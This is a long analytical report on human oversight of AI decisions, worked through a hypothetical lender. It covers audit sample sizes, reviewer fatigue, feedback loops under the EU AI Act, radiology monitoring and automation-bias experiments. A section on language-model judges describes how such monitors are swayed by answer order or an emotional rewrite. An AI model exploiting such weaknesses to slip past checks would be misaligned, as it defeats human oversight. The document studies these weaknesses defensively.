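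The confidence that language models report can be a much worse guide to whether they are right. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), Meta's chatbot gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10 in 31.7% of all legal cases tested, and ChatGPT did so in 6.7%. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), a model that labelled texts for empathy gave 78% of its labels a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 38.3% of those labels were right. A rule that referred only low-confidence cases to a reviewer would have missed most of these errors.

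Better training can make a model's stated confidence more useful for choosing which cases to review. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) did this for a model that answers questions about medical images. In one setting, flagging 10.6% of cases then caught 49.8% of the errors. This uses reviewers' time efficiently but still misses about half the errors.

With a fixed threshold, a small change in scores can also greatly change the number of cases sent to review. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), a rule accepted answers to mathematics questions if they scored at least 0.9. An adjustment to the scores lowered the highest from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero. Before releasing a new version, the lender should count how many past applications that version would refer for human review.

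If the estimate of the AI's error rate is uncertain, it is safer to assume too many errors than too few. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who decides how long to check an AI's draft. In an example where finding an error takes five minutes on average, a worker who underestimates the AI's error rate tenfold loses 33.5 minutes per task, including time later lost to missed errors, while one who overestimates it tenfold loses about 7. Lijo tested the idea on AI reviewers, with no human participants. A reviewer given an error rate ten times too low checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

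### How many cases to sample at random

If a share *e* of outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To see at least one error with confidence *C*, the lender needs this chance to be no more than 1 − *C*, which gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-e)}$$

For a 5% error rate and 95% confidence, the result is 58.4, so the lender must review 59 cases. This assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only 60% of errors, they will see errors in 3% of cases, and the lender must review 99.

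The lender already knows that about 5% of its outputs are wrong, so finding one error tells it little. It would rather know if the rate has doubled. To detect a rise from *e₀* to *e₁*, it can use the standard approximation

$$n\approx\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{e_0(1-e_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)}}{e_1-e_0}\right)^2$$

The two *z* values set the risks of a false alarm and of a missed rise. If each risk is 5% (a one-sided 5% test with 95% power), both values are 1.645, and detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 291 cases.

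The calculation for seeing one error has another use. If the lender wants to stop reviewing some type of application, it should first show that the error rate for that type is below the 2.1% threshold. That takes 144 randomly chosen cases without a single error. Lijo makes the same calculation for a break-even error rate of 0.85% and gets 352. At ten minutes a case, the lender's samples would take:

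| Purpose | Reviewers catch every error | Reviewers catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| See at least one error at a 5% rate | 59 cases, 9.8 hours | 99 cases, 16.5 hours |
| Show that the rate is below 2.1% | 144 cases, 24 hours | 241 cases, 40.2 hours |
| Detect a rise from 5% to 10% | 291 cases, 48.5 hours | 501 cases, 83.5 hours |

These numbers are valid only if reviewers never mistake a correct output for an error. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same assumption and warns that the sample would otherwise have to be much larger. A second officer could confirm each apparent error before the lender counts it. The paper adds that ruling out very low error rates is practically impossible without an enormous sample. For a rate of 0.1%, the formula gives 2,995 cases, or 499 hours of review.

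A sample that is large enough for the whole system may be too small for one group. If 5% of applicants are self-employed, a sample of 59 will contain about three of them. To learn about self-employed applicants, the lender has to draw a separate sample from that group.

Confidence scores can help in choosing which answers to review, even if they are wrong as probabilities. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, divided a model's answers into bands by stated confidence and drew a random sample from each. People check answers from every band, so the method doesn't require the scores to be accurate. With 200 human checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points when each band's sample was proportional to its size, and 4.56 when all the samples were the same size.

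### Whether 50 chatbot answers were too few

The team behind the chatbot in Paul and Nandy's evaluation checked 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, or 0.4%. The pipeline judged this far too few to detect a "5% quality deviation" at 95% confidence, but Paul and Nandy do not define the deviation or report the required number. The verdict depends heavily on what the phrase means:

| Possible meaning | Answers needed | Hours at ten minutes each |
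|---|---|---|
| See at least one bad answer if 5% are bad | 59 | 9.8 |
| Estimate a rate near 5% to within 5 points | 73 | 12.2 |
| Detect a rise from 5% to 10% | 291 | 48.5 |
| Detect a rise by a twentieth, from 5% to 5.25% | About 84,000 | 14,000 |

Checking 50 answers is nearly enough to see whether bad answers occur at all. If 5% of answers are bad, 50 checks will include at least one of them 92% of the time. But "far too few" is a fair description if the purpose is to detect a change in the error rate. If the team raised an alarm at six or more bad answers, which would keep false alarms below 5%, it would notice a doubling of the error rate from 5% to 10% only 38% of the time.

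The 0.4% sampling rate is not very informative, because a sample of 50 answers from a million would be almost as likely to include an error as 50 from 12,000. If the lender sampled 0.4% of its 2,000 outputs, it would check eight and have only a 34% chance of seeing an error. A company should therefore set the number of outputs to review for each purpose, and use a percentage only if it wants to spread the work evenly.

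The team can also combine its checks over several days. Detecting the chatbot's rise in hallucinations from 3.2% to 7.1% requires checking about 334 answers, assuming reviewers recognise every hallucination. At 50 a day, that would take about a week, during which the chatbot would give about 6,000 answers with hallucinations at the higher rate. Running the fixed set of 500 questions after each rebuild would be faster.

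### Full queues and tired reviewers

The referral rule treats each case separately, but each case added to a queue delays the others. Saketos and colleagues add the cost of this delay to the cost of review, so their threshold rises as the queue grows. If congestion costs the lender €20 per extra case, its threshold rises from 2.1% to 3.7%.

Queues become a problem before the work exceeds the staff's capacity. In the simplest textbook model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, an average of four cases are waiting or under review when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. At 95%, the average is 19. The lender should therefore leave its officers some spare time, even if it looks inefficient.

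When the queue in Saketos and colleagues' model is full, the system gives its own answer without review. This could be harmful at the lender, because a sudden rise in referrals may mean that its model has started to fail. The lender should hold refusal letters when the queue is full and investigate the rise. Automatically raising the threshold would clear the queue but hide the problem.

Saketos and colleagues also assume that reviewers are always right. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead simulates people who become less accurate as they review more cases. The fatigue curves are assumptions, but they show why reviewing more cases may not catch more errors. Suppose one case in ten is wrong. Officers who review 250 cases and catch 60% of the errors find 15. If they review 400 cases and fatigue means they catch only 30%, they find 12.

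Even without a heavy caseload, people may stop taking warnings seriously if most turn out to be unimportant, a problem called alert fatigue. The 2.1% threshold could cause it, because an officer reading cases just above the threshold will find nothing wrong in about 47 out of 48. The calculation assumes that the officer keeps reading carefully anyway. A higher threshold would miss some errors that the calculation treats as worth catching, but it might keep the catch rate from falling. The lender can find out only by measuring the catch rate at different thresholds.

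Drift alerts can cause the same fatigue. One remedy, covered in the review by Nirujan and colleagues, is Leest and colleagues' causal map of the system, which traces a change to its likely source. An analyst can act on an alert like "average income fell because supplier B changed its file format", but after one like "income distribution has shifted" they still have to find the cause.

### Language models that select the cases

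A company can also have a language model, called a judge, read every output and send the doubtful ones to a person. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) proposes a panel of judges to check a chatbot's answers against legal criteria such as transparency and data protection. If the judges disagree, a person decides.

Dussert tested four small models as judges on 49 annotated cases, and they agreed with the expected answers 51.5% to 71.9% of the time. Changing only the order of the checklist questions lowered one judge's agreement on data protection from 77.5% to 52.5%. The size of that drop is very uncertain because there were only about ten cases per criterion. A stable judge is not necessarily accurate, since the only one whose overall score did not change with the order was also the least accurate.

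Larger tests confirm the problem for small models. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) asked four small open models which of two answers was better, then swapped the order of the answers and asked again. The models reversed 31.5% to 50.4% of their verdicts. When they judged 100 of the pairs again in the same order, no verdict changed, so the swap caused the reversals. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reversing the order of the parties and their arguments also changed many results when language models decided legal disputes.

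The newest large models are much less sensitive to order. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that swapping two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts by language models from 2026, beyond the changes that occur by chance, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for two models from 2024. But all eight of the cheaper "typed decision models" they tested, which return a probability for each option without writing text, had a clear position bias. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone swayed both kinds of judge and lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

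A practical response is to ask the judge twice, with the order reversed, and refer the case if the verdict changes. Shaik and colleagues' results support this. The judges' first verdicts were right 60% to 69% of the time when the verdict stayed the same, and 47% to 51% when it changed. Disagreement between different judges may be a weaker signal than Dussert hopes. Lukassen and colleagues found that the same prompts tend to mislead both kinds of model, and a case won't be referred if the judges agree because they made the same mistake.

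A judge's overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well it selects cases, since a judge that accepted all of the lender's outputs would be 95% accurate but refer none for review. Choi and colleagues measured how often judges accept right and wrong answers. On questions that combine text and images, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken, accepted 84.4% of right answers and 40.2% of wrong ones. At those rates, a judge would refer about 356 of the lender's 2,000 outputs, including 60 wrong ones, compared with about 18 in a random selection of the same size. But it would accept the other 40 wrong outputs, and officers who catch 60% of the errors they review would find only 36 of the day's 100.

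Reviewing some of the cases that the software passes can partly make up for the errors it misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in the US food assistance programme. In the simulation, when AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing just the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that number to 25.

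A judge cannot easily replace the random sample either. People must first check enough of its verdicts to measure how often it is wrong, and this usually takes more work than it saves. Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairings of a judge with a model on each of two benchmarks. Even under ideal conditions, the judge reduced the number of human checks in only six pairings on one benchmark and in none on the other. The lender would still need people to sample the roughly 1,640 outputs a day that the judge passes, 40 of which are errors. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of those errors, the random sample would need at least 121 outputs, which would take 20 hours to check.

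## Returning a reviewer's verdict to the system

When a credit officer overrides a refusal, one applicant gets a loan, but the model will repeat the mistake unless the verdict also changes how the system treats other applicants. Few published designs do this. Nirujan and colleagues found that existing mechanisms rarely join signals from the running system, the model's history, the people responsible and the compliance evidence into a closed loop. In Goncalves and Correia's design, governance decisions do feed back into the system, through new thresholds, retraining or a different interface.

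### What a verdict can change

The lender might divide the authority to act on verdicts like this:

| What changes | Who authorises it | How fast it acts | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single case | Credit officer | Minutes | That application, with corrected inputs |
| A threshold, such as the 20% cut-off | Risk owner | Days | Past applications under the old and new values, by group |
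| A rule, such as when to query the credit register | Someone other than its author | One or two weeks | Recent cases, to see which results change |
| Training data | Credit specialist | The next monthly retraining | The new labels, then the whole model |
| The model's inputs or design | Compliance officer, at the release gate | Weeks | Everything the gate covers |
| Use of the system | Head of credit to halt it, management board to withdraw it | Minutes to halt | The manual process, then the corrected system before a restart |

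A single verdict is enough to correct the case reviewed, but it is weak evidence for changing anything else. If the lender raised its cut-off to 31% to approve one wrongly refused applicant, it would also approve everyone whose risk really is 25% or 30%. The head of credit should still be able to halt the system on weak evidence, even though this affects every applicant, because a day of manual decisions usually does less damage than a day of harmful automated ones. The lender should require much stronger evidence before restarting it.

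Rules need a more formal procedure, because a badly written one can affect thousands of cases before anybody notices. Goncalves and Correia describe one for the matrix that links legal duties to technical checks. Each version of the matrix has an owner, at least one reviewer and an approver. Nobody can edit a version after publication, and each pipeline run records which version it used. The lender could treat its credit rules the same way. It should also check every change against the changes planned in its technical documentation, since an unplanned change may require a new conformity assessment.

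### One refusal, from override to outcome

The officer overturned the refusal of application 48213, from the self-employed applicant, because the €14,000 debt was out of date. If the lender has a working feedback loop, the case might continue as follows.

| Date | What happens | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | The officer corrects the debt, reruns the model and approves the loan | Override record, with the reason and the input concerned |
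| 31 March | An analyst finds 30 overrides that month that name existing debt | Issue 112, with links to the 30 cases |
| 3 April | The analyst checks 200 random applications and finds eight out-of-date debts | The sample, how the analyst drew it, and the results |
| 8 April | The risk owner approves a rule to query the register again if an entry is over 30 days old | Both versions of the rule, its author and approver, and the test results |
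| 15 April | Officers reopen earlier refusals that relied on old entries | List of reopened cases and new decisions |
| 2 May | Version 15, trained on corrected debts, passes the release gate | Data version, evidence bundle and a link to issue 112 |
| The following March | The applicant has made 12 payments on time | Repayment to date, in a separate field from the verdict |

The analyst can count the 30 overrides only because officers chose the input from a fixed list. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in hospitals, where a reader who rates an AI output negatively gets a questionnaire with fixed reasons. Free text is still useful for unexpected problems, but it is harder to count.

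The random check on 3 April is necessary because the overrides come only from files that officers opened. Eight out of 200 is 4%, or about 80 of the day's 2,000 applications, but with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 40 to 150.

Before approving the rule, the risk owner sees how it would have changed one past day's decisions. Twelve refusals become approvals, and five approvals become refusals because the old entries had missed new loans. If the analyst had tested the rule only on the 30 overrides, those five would not have shown up.

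The rule accounts for most of the improvement here, and it takes effect almost a month before the new model. Retraining helps only to the extent that out-of-date debts had also distorted the training data. If the model had instead relied on the wrong feature, the lender would have needed one of the corrections from the explainability stage.

### The hazard that the AI Act calls a feedback loop

The AI Act uses "feedback loop" for a hazard in which a system's outputs return as its inputs and amplify its errors. Article 15(4) (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to remove, or at least minimise, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" affect later inputs, and to address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures. Engineers usually use the term for something they want, so a lender that writes "we have implemented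 a feedback loop" in its technical documentation should say which meaning it intends.

It is debatable whether the paragraph covers a model that staff retrain each month and pass through a gate. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read it as aimed at online learning, where a model keeps updating while in use. They add that Article 15(1), which requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, may still cover systems trained offline. Article 10 also requires providers to examine their data for possible biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations" (Springlex, *Article 10 Data and data governance*). That wording is not limited to systems that continue to learn. The lender should therefore assume it has to deal with the hazard.

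The July 2026 amendment does not appear to have changed Article 15, which is absent from the list of changes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendment added Article 4a, which broadens the legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. A lender may need such data to check whether a feedback loop is harming one group.

The lender's feedback loop for reviewers can become self-reinforcing. If officers mostly agree with the model and the lender trains the next version on their verdicts, that version learns largely from its predecessor's outputs.

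### A small simulation

Suppose 1,000 self-employed people apply in each round, and a round lasts long enough to show who repays. If they all got loans, 12% would default. The model wrongly estimates 25% for all of them, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%. Each retraining moves the estimate halfway towards the default rate in the new training labels:

$$e_{t+1}=\frac{e_t+d_t}{2}$$

Here *eₜ* is the estimate in round *t*, and *dₜ* is the share of new labels that are "default". If there are no new labels, the estimate does not change. The table compares three sources of labels, using expected values.

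| Source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved loans alone | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Verdicts of officers who confirm 90% of refusals | 25% | 57.5% | 73.8% | 81.9% | 85.9% |
| Repayment of 50 loans approved at random, then of all loans | 25% | 18.5% | 15.3% | 13.6% | 12.8% |

With data from approved loans alone, the error persists but never grows. The lender refuses the whole group, so it gets no repayment data that could correct the estimate.

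Training on verdicts is much worse. A confirmed refusal is recorded as a default and an overturned one as a repaid loan, so 90% of the new labels are "default". The estimate moves towards the share of refusals that officers confirm, and they would have to overturn more than 80% of refusals to bring it below the 20% cut-off. The model would also look accurate when measured against these labels. If it refused all 1,000 applicants, it would match 90% of the labels, even though 880 of the applicants would have repaid.

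The lender could avoid this loop by still acting on the officers' verdicts but updating the estimate from repayments. The officers overturn 100 refusals, and those applicants get loans. If 12% of them defaulted, the estimate would fall to 18.5% after one round, just as it does with random approvals. But officers don't choose at random. If they picked only applicants with large savings, the default rate might be 4%, and the model would then underestimate the risk of the others.

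The halfway step is arbitrary, and changing it would mainly alter the speed. Giving everyone in the group the same estimate is a bigger simplification, because a real model's estimates also depend on data on other applicants. This influence may help the self-employed or harm them further.

### Selective labels and runaway loops

The lender sees outcomes only for the people it approved, which researchers call a selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to work on bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. A court can observe whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases them. The paper also cites findings that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair a lending algorithm is for all applicants.

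Predictive policing produces a runaway loop by adding misleading data. Deman (2026) explains that when software marks a neighbourhood as high-risk, more police go there and record more offences, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. Deman cites Lum and Isaac's 2016 analysis of PredPol in Oakland, which found that the software would have targeted Black residents for drug offences at about twice the rate of White residents, even though drug use was similar and race was not an explicit input.

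*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example of how retraining on approved applicants can make an error worse. Every applicant in the example would repay. The model's one input, *x*, is 1 for 10% of applicants and −1 for the other 90%. The model multiplies *x* by a weight between zero and a fixed maximum, and approves applicants who score zero or more. With any positive weight, it approves only the 10%. They all repay, so retraining on their loans raises the weight to its maximum, which makes the model as confident as possible that they will repay and that the other 90% will default. Retraining on everyone's outcomes would have set the weight to zero, and the model would have approved them all.

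The example depends on a model with a single weight, where favorable evidence about one group automatically lowers the estimate for the other. A more flexible model might learn nothing about the 90%, like the lender's model in the first row of the simulation.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose also training on refused applicants, whose outcomes are unknown. The lender sets a lowest and a highest plausible chance of repayment for each, and trains the model against the worst case within that range. Data on similar approved applicants helps narrow the range. If approved applicants one unit away on the model's inputs repay 80% of the time, and the chance can change by at most 15 points per unit, a refused applicant's chance is between 65% and 95%.

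They tested this on simulated loans, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds and a model whose decisions also changed people's credit scores. Of the methods compared, theirs stayed closest to a model that had been given every outcome. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly as training on the latest approved loans alone, so a longer history of approvals would probably not fix the problem. The weak point is the 15-point limit, which the lender cannot learn from approved loans when a fixed cut-off decides who gets one. The lender has to assume a value or approve a few people at random.

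Refusals can also affect the applicants themselves. In the lending simulation in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), an approved person's credit score can rise, but a refused person's stays the same. Someone the model wrongly refuses therefore never gets the chance to build the record that would correct the model's mistake.

Research on real overrides is another reason not to train on verdicts. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most lenders' overrides are either no better than random or systematically favour already advantaged groups. A model trained on such verdicts would learn loan officers' preferences as if they were facts about repayment.

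### Breaking the loop, and what it costs

**Random approvals** are the most direct remedy, since they produce the missing outcomes. If each default costs the lender €5,000 and 12% of 50 randomly approved applicants default, the lender loses €30,000, before counting interest from the others. If the model's 25% estimate is right, the lender loses about €62,500. Fifty loans may also be too few. In the simulation, there is about a one in four chance that eight or more default, which would leave the estimate above the cut-off after the first round. With 200 loans, the chance that the estimate stays above the cut-off falls to about 8%, but the expected losses are four times as high.

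A loan that someone cannot repay harms the borrower too, and consumer credit law may not allow it. The lender could limit the experiment to small loans and to applicants just above the cut-off, but it would learn nothing about people the model rates as much riskier.

Random audits of unflagged cases are cheaper because they take only officers' time. They reveal wrong inputs and poor reasoning, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender must record how likely each case was to be selected for review. Suppose officers review all 400 outputs that the software flags and find 60 errors, then audit 80 of the other 1,600 and find two. Pooling the 480 cases gives an error rate of 12.9%. But each audited case represents 20 unflagged ones, so the two errors represent about 40, and the estimated rate across all 2,000 outputs is about 100 errors, or 5%. Training data need the same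 weights, or the model will greatly overestimate the error rate.

In a blind second review, another officer decides the case without seeing the model's output or the first verdict. If first reviewers overturn 10% of refusals of self-employed people and blind reviewers approve 40% of a comparable sample of refusals, the first reviewers are probably following the model. At ten minutes a case, 50 blind reviews a week take a little over eight hours. Blind reviews do not help if both officers share a mistaken belief about self-employed people.

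Most second reviews will find no errors. *Re-defining Radiology Quality Assurance (QA)* (2022) criticizes random second readings of medical scans because they take up specialists' time and mostly confirm the first reading. It proposes concentrating on cases where an AI system and the radiologist disagree. This saves time, but it cannot find the errors that both make, which are the ones a self-reinforcing loop preserves. The lender should therefore also have some randomly chosen cases reviewed.

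Keeping verdicts apart from outcomes costs almost nothing in software. The record for application 48213 could have these fields:

```
model's estimate:   31%, version 14
officer's verdict:  approve, after correcting existing debt
officer saw model:  yes
why selected:       routine review of refusals
outcome:            unknown until March next year
use in training:    corrected debt now, outcome when known
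```

The lender can no longer use verdicts to fill the gaps in its repayment history, so it has fewer labels and has to wait longer for them. It can still use verdicts to train a separate model that predicts which cases need review, as long as nobody treats that model's output as a risk of default.

Finally, each new version should pass a test on cases that nobody used to train or adjust it. If those cases are all approved loans, the test leaves out rejected applicants, just as the training data does. A better test set would include applicants approved at random, and the lender would have to keep them out of training even though they are the most informative data it has. It would also need to add new ones regularly, because a three-year-old test set is a poor guide to how the system performs on today's applicants.

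Good results from a test before release are still provisional. Jönsson and colleagues recommend releasing systems in stages, setting thresholds for each stage in advance, and giving the most weight to evidence from actual use. The lender could first use a retrained model on a tenth of its applications and compare the results with the old model's decisions before using the new model for the rest.

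### Late outcomes and imperfect substitutes

A lender should not label a loan as repaid just because it has gone three months without a missed payment. Waiting for the final outcome is safer, but then the model learns from applicants who may have borrowed several years ago. Lenders can instead use an early substitute for the final outcome, such as whether the borrower missed a payment in the first three months.

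The substitute may mean different things for different people. Suppose that 40% of employees who miss an early payment later default, but only 15% of self-employed people do, because many of them were waiting for a client to pay. A model trained on missed payments would overstate self-employed people's risk of default, and retraining on more of the same data would not help. In a lending example in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), accuracy fell steadily as the recorded repayments became more biased, because the model had no information about the bias.

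The lender can check how well an early signal substitutes for the final result by using older loans, where it knows both. It should do this separately for each group and repeat it when the economy changes. Refused applicants have no final result to compare. If the credit register shows their repayments on a loan from another lender, these may give a rough idea, but they are also an imperfect substitute because that loan may have been smaller or had a lower rate.

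### Radiology reports as labels in Assess-AI

Hospitals that use AI to read medical scans have a similar problem, since they often lack a definitive diagnosis to compare its results with. Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology (ACR), uses the radiologist's written report as a substitute. A hospital submits the AI's result, data about the scan and the patient, and the report with identifying details removed. A language model then extracts the finding from the report. In an example from the ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the finding is whether the radiologist reports bleeding inside the skull, recorded as "positive" or "negative". The registry compares this finding with the AI's result.

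Each month, the hospital can see how often the AI tool and the radiologist agreed and compare its rate with the national one. If disagreements increase, staff extract the cases, match them to patients inside the hospital's own network and look for the cause, according to the American College of Radiology's (ACR) *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025). The ACR (2026) calls this a closed-loop workflow, but the registry closes only part of the loop because the hospital still has to decide what to do with the finding. To help with this, the ACR advises hospitals to monitor for drift and define rules for stopping an AI tool, in a practice parameter it approved in 2026 with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine.

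Clinicians have to examine the cases because a disagreement does not show what went wrong. The AI may have missed a bleed, the radiologist may have missed it, or the language model may have misread the report. Each cause needs a different correction, and retraining the AI to match the report would be right only in the first case. The ACR acknowledges the last possibility by calling the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth".

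The cause may also lie in the scans. The registry records equipment and protocols, but *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) argues that such data cannot show whether incoming images still resemble those on which the hospital tested the AI. The lender would have the same problem if it tracked which supplier provided its income data but not how the supplier calculated income.

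Participation in the registry was still limited when *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* (Radiology Business) reported four health systems fully live and dozens more joining. Many hospitals have no routine monitoring to build on. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants did not monitor their AI at all, mostly because their projects were at an early stage. Those with a method often compared results with reports by hand.

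Agreement is harder to interpret than disagreement, because radiologists may see the AI's result before they write their reports. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a study of 650 scans, all 18 radiologists had full access to the AI's output while reporting. If a radiologist accepts a wrong result, the registry counts the case as agreement and nobody investigates it. A hospital could estimate how often this happens by having a second radiologist read a random sample of the agreed cases without seeing the AI's output or the first report.

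## Whether reviewers catch errors in practice

Experiments can show whether reviewers check an AI's output or merely follow it, because the researchers know the right answer and can compare people working with and without AI. Records from working systems are more realistic, but most show only how often people changed an output, which is a poor measure of how many errors they caught.

### Wrong advice in medical experiments

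In one laboratory experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn ligament in 200 knee scans. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once alone and once with an AI's diagnosis and its confidence, with a 14-day break in between. On average, they were right 87.2% of the time alone and 96.4% of the time with the AI.

The clinicians made 290 errors in the AI-assisted round. The researchers attributed 132 of these (45.5%) to automation bias. In each, a clinician who had been right alone gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing a wrong one from the AI. These cases made up only 1.7% of the 8,000 readings. In 833 other readings, a clinician corrected a mistake after seeing the AI's correct diagnosis.

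To see how well the clinicians caught the AI's errors, one has to look only at the readings where the AI was wrong, about 9% of the total:

| Clinician without AI | Clinician with AI | Share of all readings |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 5.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 1.7% |
| Wrong | Right | 0.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1.3% |

Their final diagnosis was right in about two thirds of these readings. When they had been right on their own, they switched to a wrong answer about a quarter of the time. Some of those switches might have happened anyway, since people don't always read a difficult scan the same way twice.

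Radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced ones, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. (This 45.5% has nothing to do with the one from the knee experiment.)

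It is hard to say why the results differ so much. The knee clinicians saw how confident the AI was and had already seen examples of its mistakes, whereas the radiologists had just watched it get ten cases right in a row. The tasks also differed, and judging how suspicious a shadow looks probably left more room for a suggestion to sway the radiologist than the knee task did.

The two experiments suggest that the lender is optimistic in assuming its credit officers catch 60% of wrong outputs. Officers would catch about 67 of the day's 100 errors if they performed like the knee clinicians, and about 20 if they performed like the inexperienced radiologists. Unlike a scan, which contains the evidence of a tear, a loan application does not contain the evidence of whether the applicant will repay, so credit officers have a harder job than either group in this respect.

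### Whether warnings help

The AI Act requires that overseers remain aware of automation bias, so it matters whether awareness reduces the bias. The knee clinicians knew in advance that they should not rely completely on the AI, especially when its confidence was low. They still followed its wrong diagnoses most often in a range where its stated confidence was only 25%. When the researchers interviewed 20 of them afterwards, all denied that the AI had misled them.

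In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute found that a warning gave participants in a classification task some protection against the AI's mistakes. Even with the warning, people who had AI support made more errors than people who worked unaided.

Giving people more to read does not reliably help either. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered hard questions with help from a 2023 version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. The participants knew that the model was right most of the time. Half of them first read arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not more accurate overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A credit officer who has time to look into a case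 may therefore just collect reasons to agree with the model.

The knee researchers suggest changing what reviewers see instead. They identified a middle range of AI outputs, covering 16 of the 200 scans, in which a diagnosis was more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one. They estimated that if the clinicians had read those 16 scans without AI, the number of misled readings would have fallen by 41.7% and the number of corrected ones by only 3.2%. Total errors would have fallen by about 9%, from 290 to 265. The estimate reuses the clinicians' earlier answers, so nobody has yet shown that the approach works with people who know the AI's diagnosis is sometimes withheld. For applications where its model is unreliable, such as those from self-employed people, the lender could similarly hide the score until the officer has recorded a view.

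### Discriminatory advice

The experiment closest to the lender's situation comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants. The applicants were real people from an earlier stage of the experiment, in which those applying for loans had received a small sum that tripled in value and decided how much of it to pay back. The bankers' earnings depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had returned, so they had some reason to choose well.

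About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory, generic one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those who used the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the preference for one nationality. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, about equally in all three groups.

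Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Participants often ignored the AI's grades even when the difference between two applicants was large, although most would have earned more by following them. The AI still reversed the direction of gender discrimination in their decisions, so a lender cannot assume that officers who often override the AI are protecting applicants from a biased model.

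The experiment used small sums and short profiles, and a real credit officer has more information and more at stake. But 13 participants also took part in follow-up interviews and workshops, and their accounts of their real jobs were consistent with its results. They said they put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. They also complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The lender could do this fairly cheaply by showing each officer how often they override refusals for different groups of applicants, compared with colleagues who see similar cases.

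### Whether people and AI do better together

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding outcomes that effective oversight might achieve. A person might take over when the system fails, detect and correct its errors, or work with it so well that the two outperform either alone. The last, synergy, has the most experimental evidence.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

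The average hides a large difference. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
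| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

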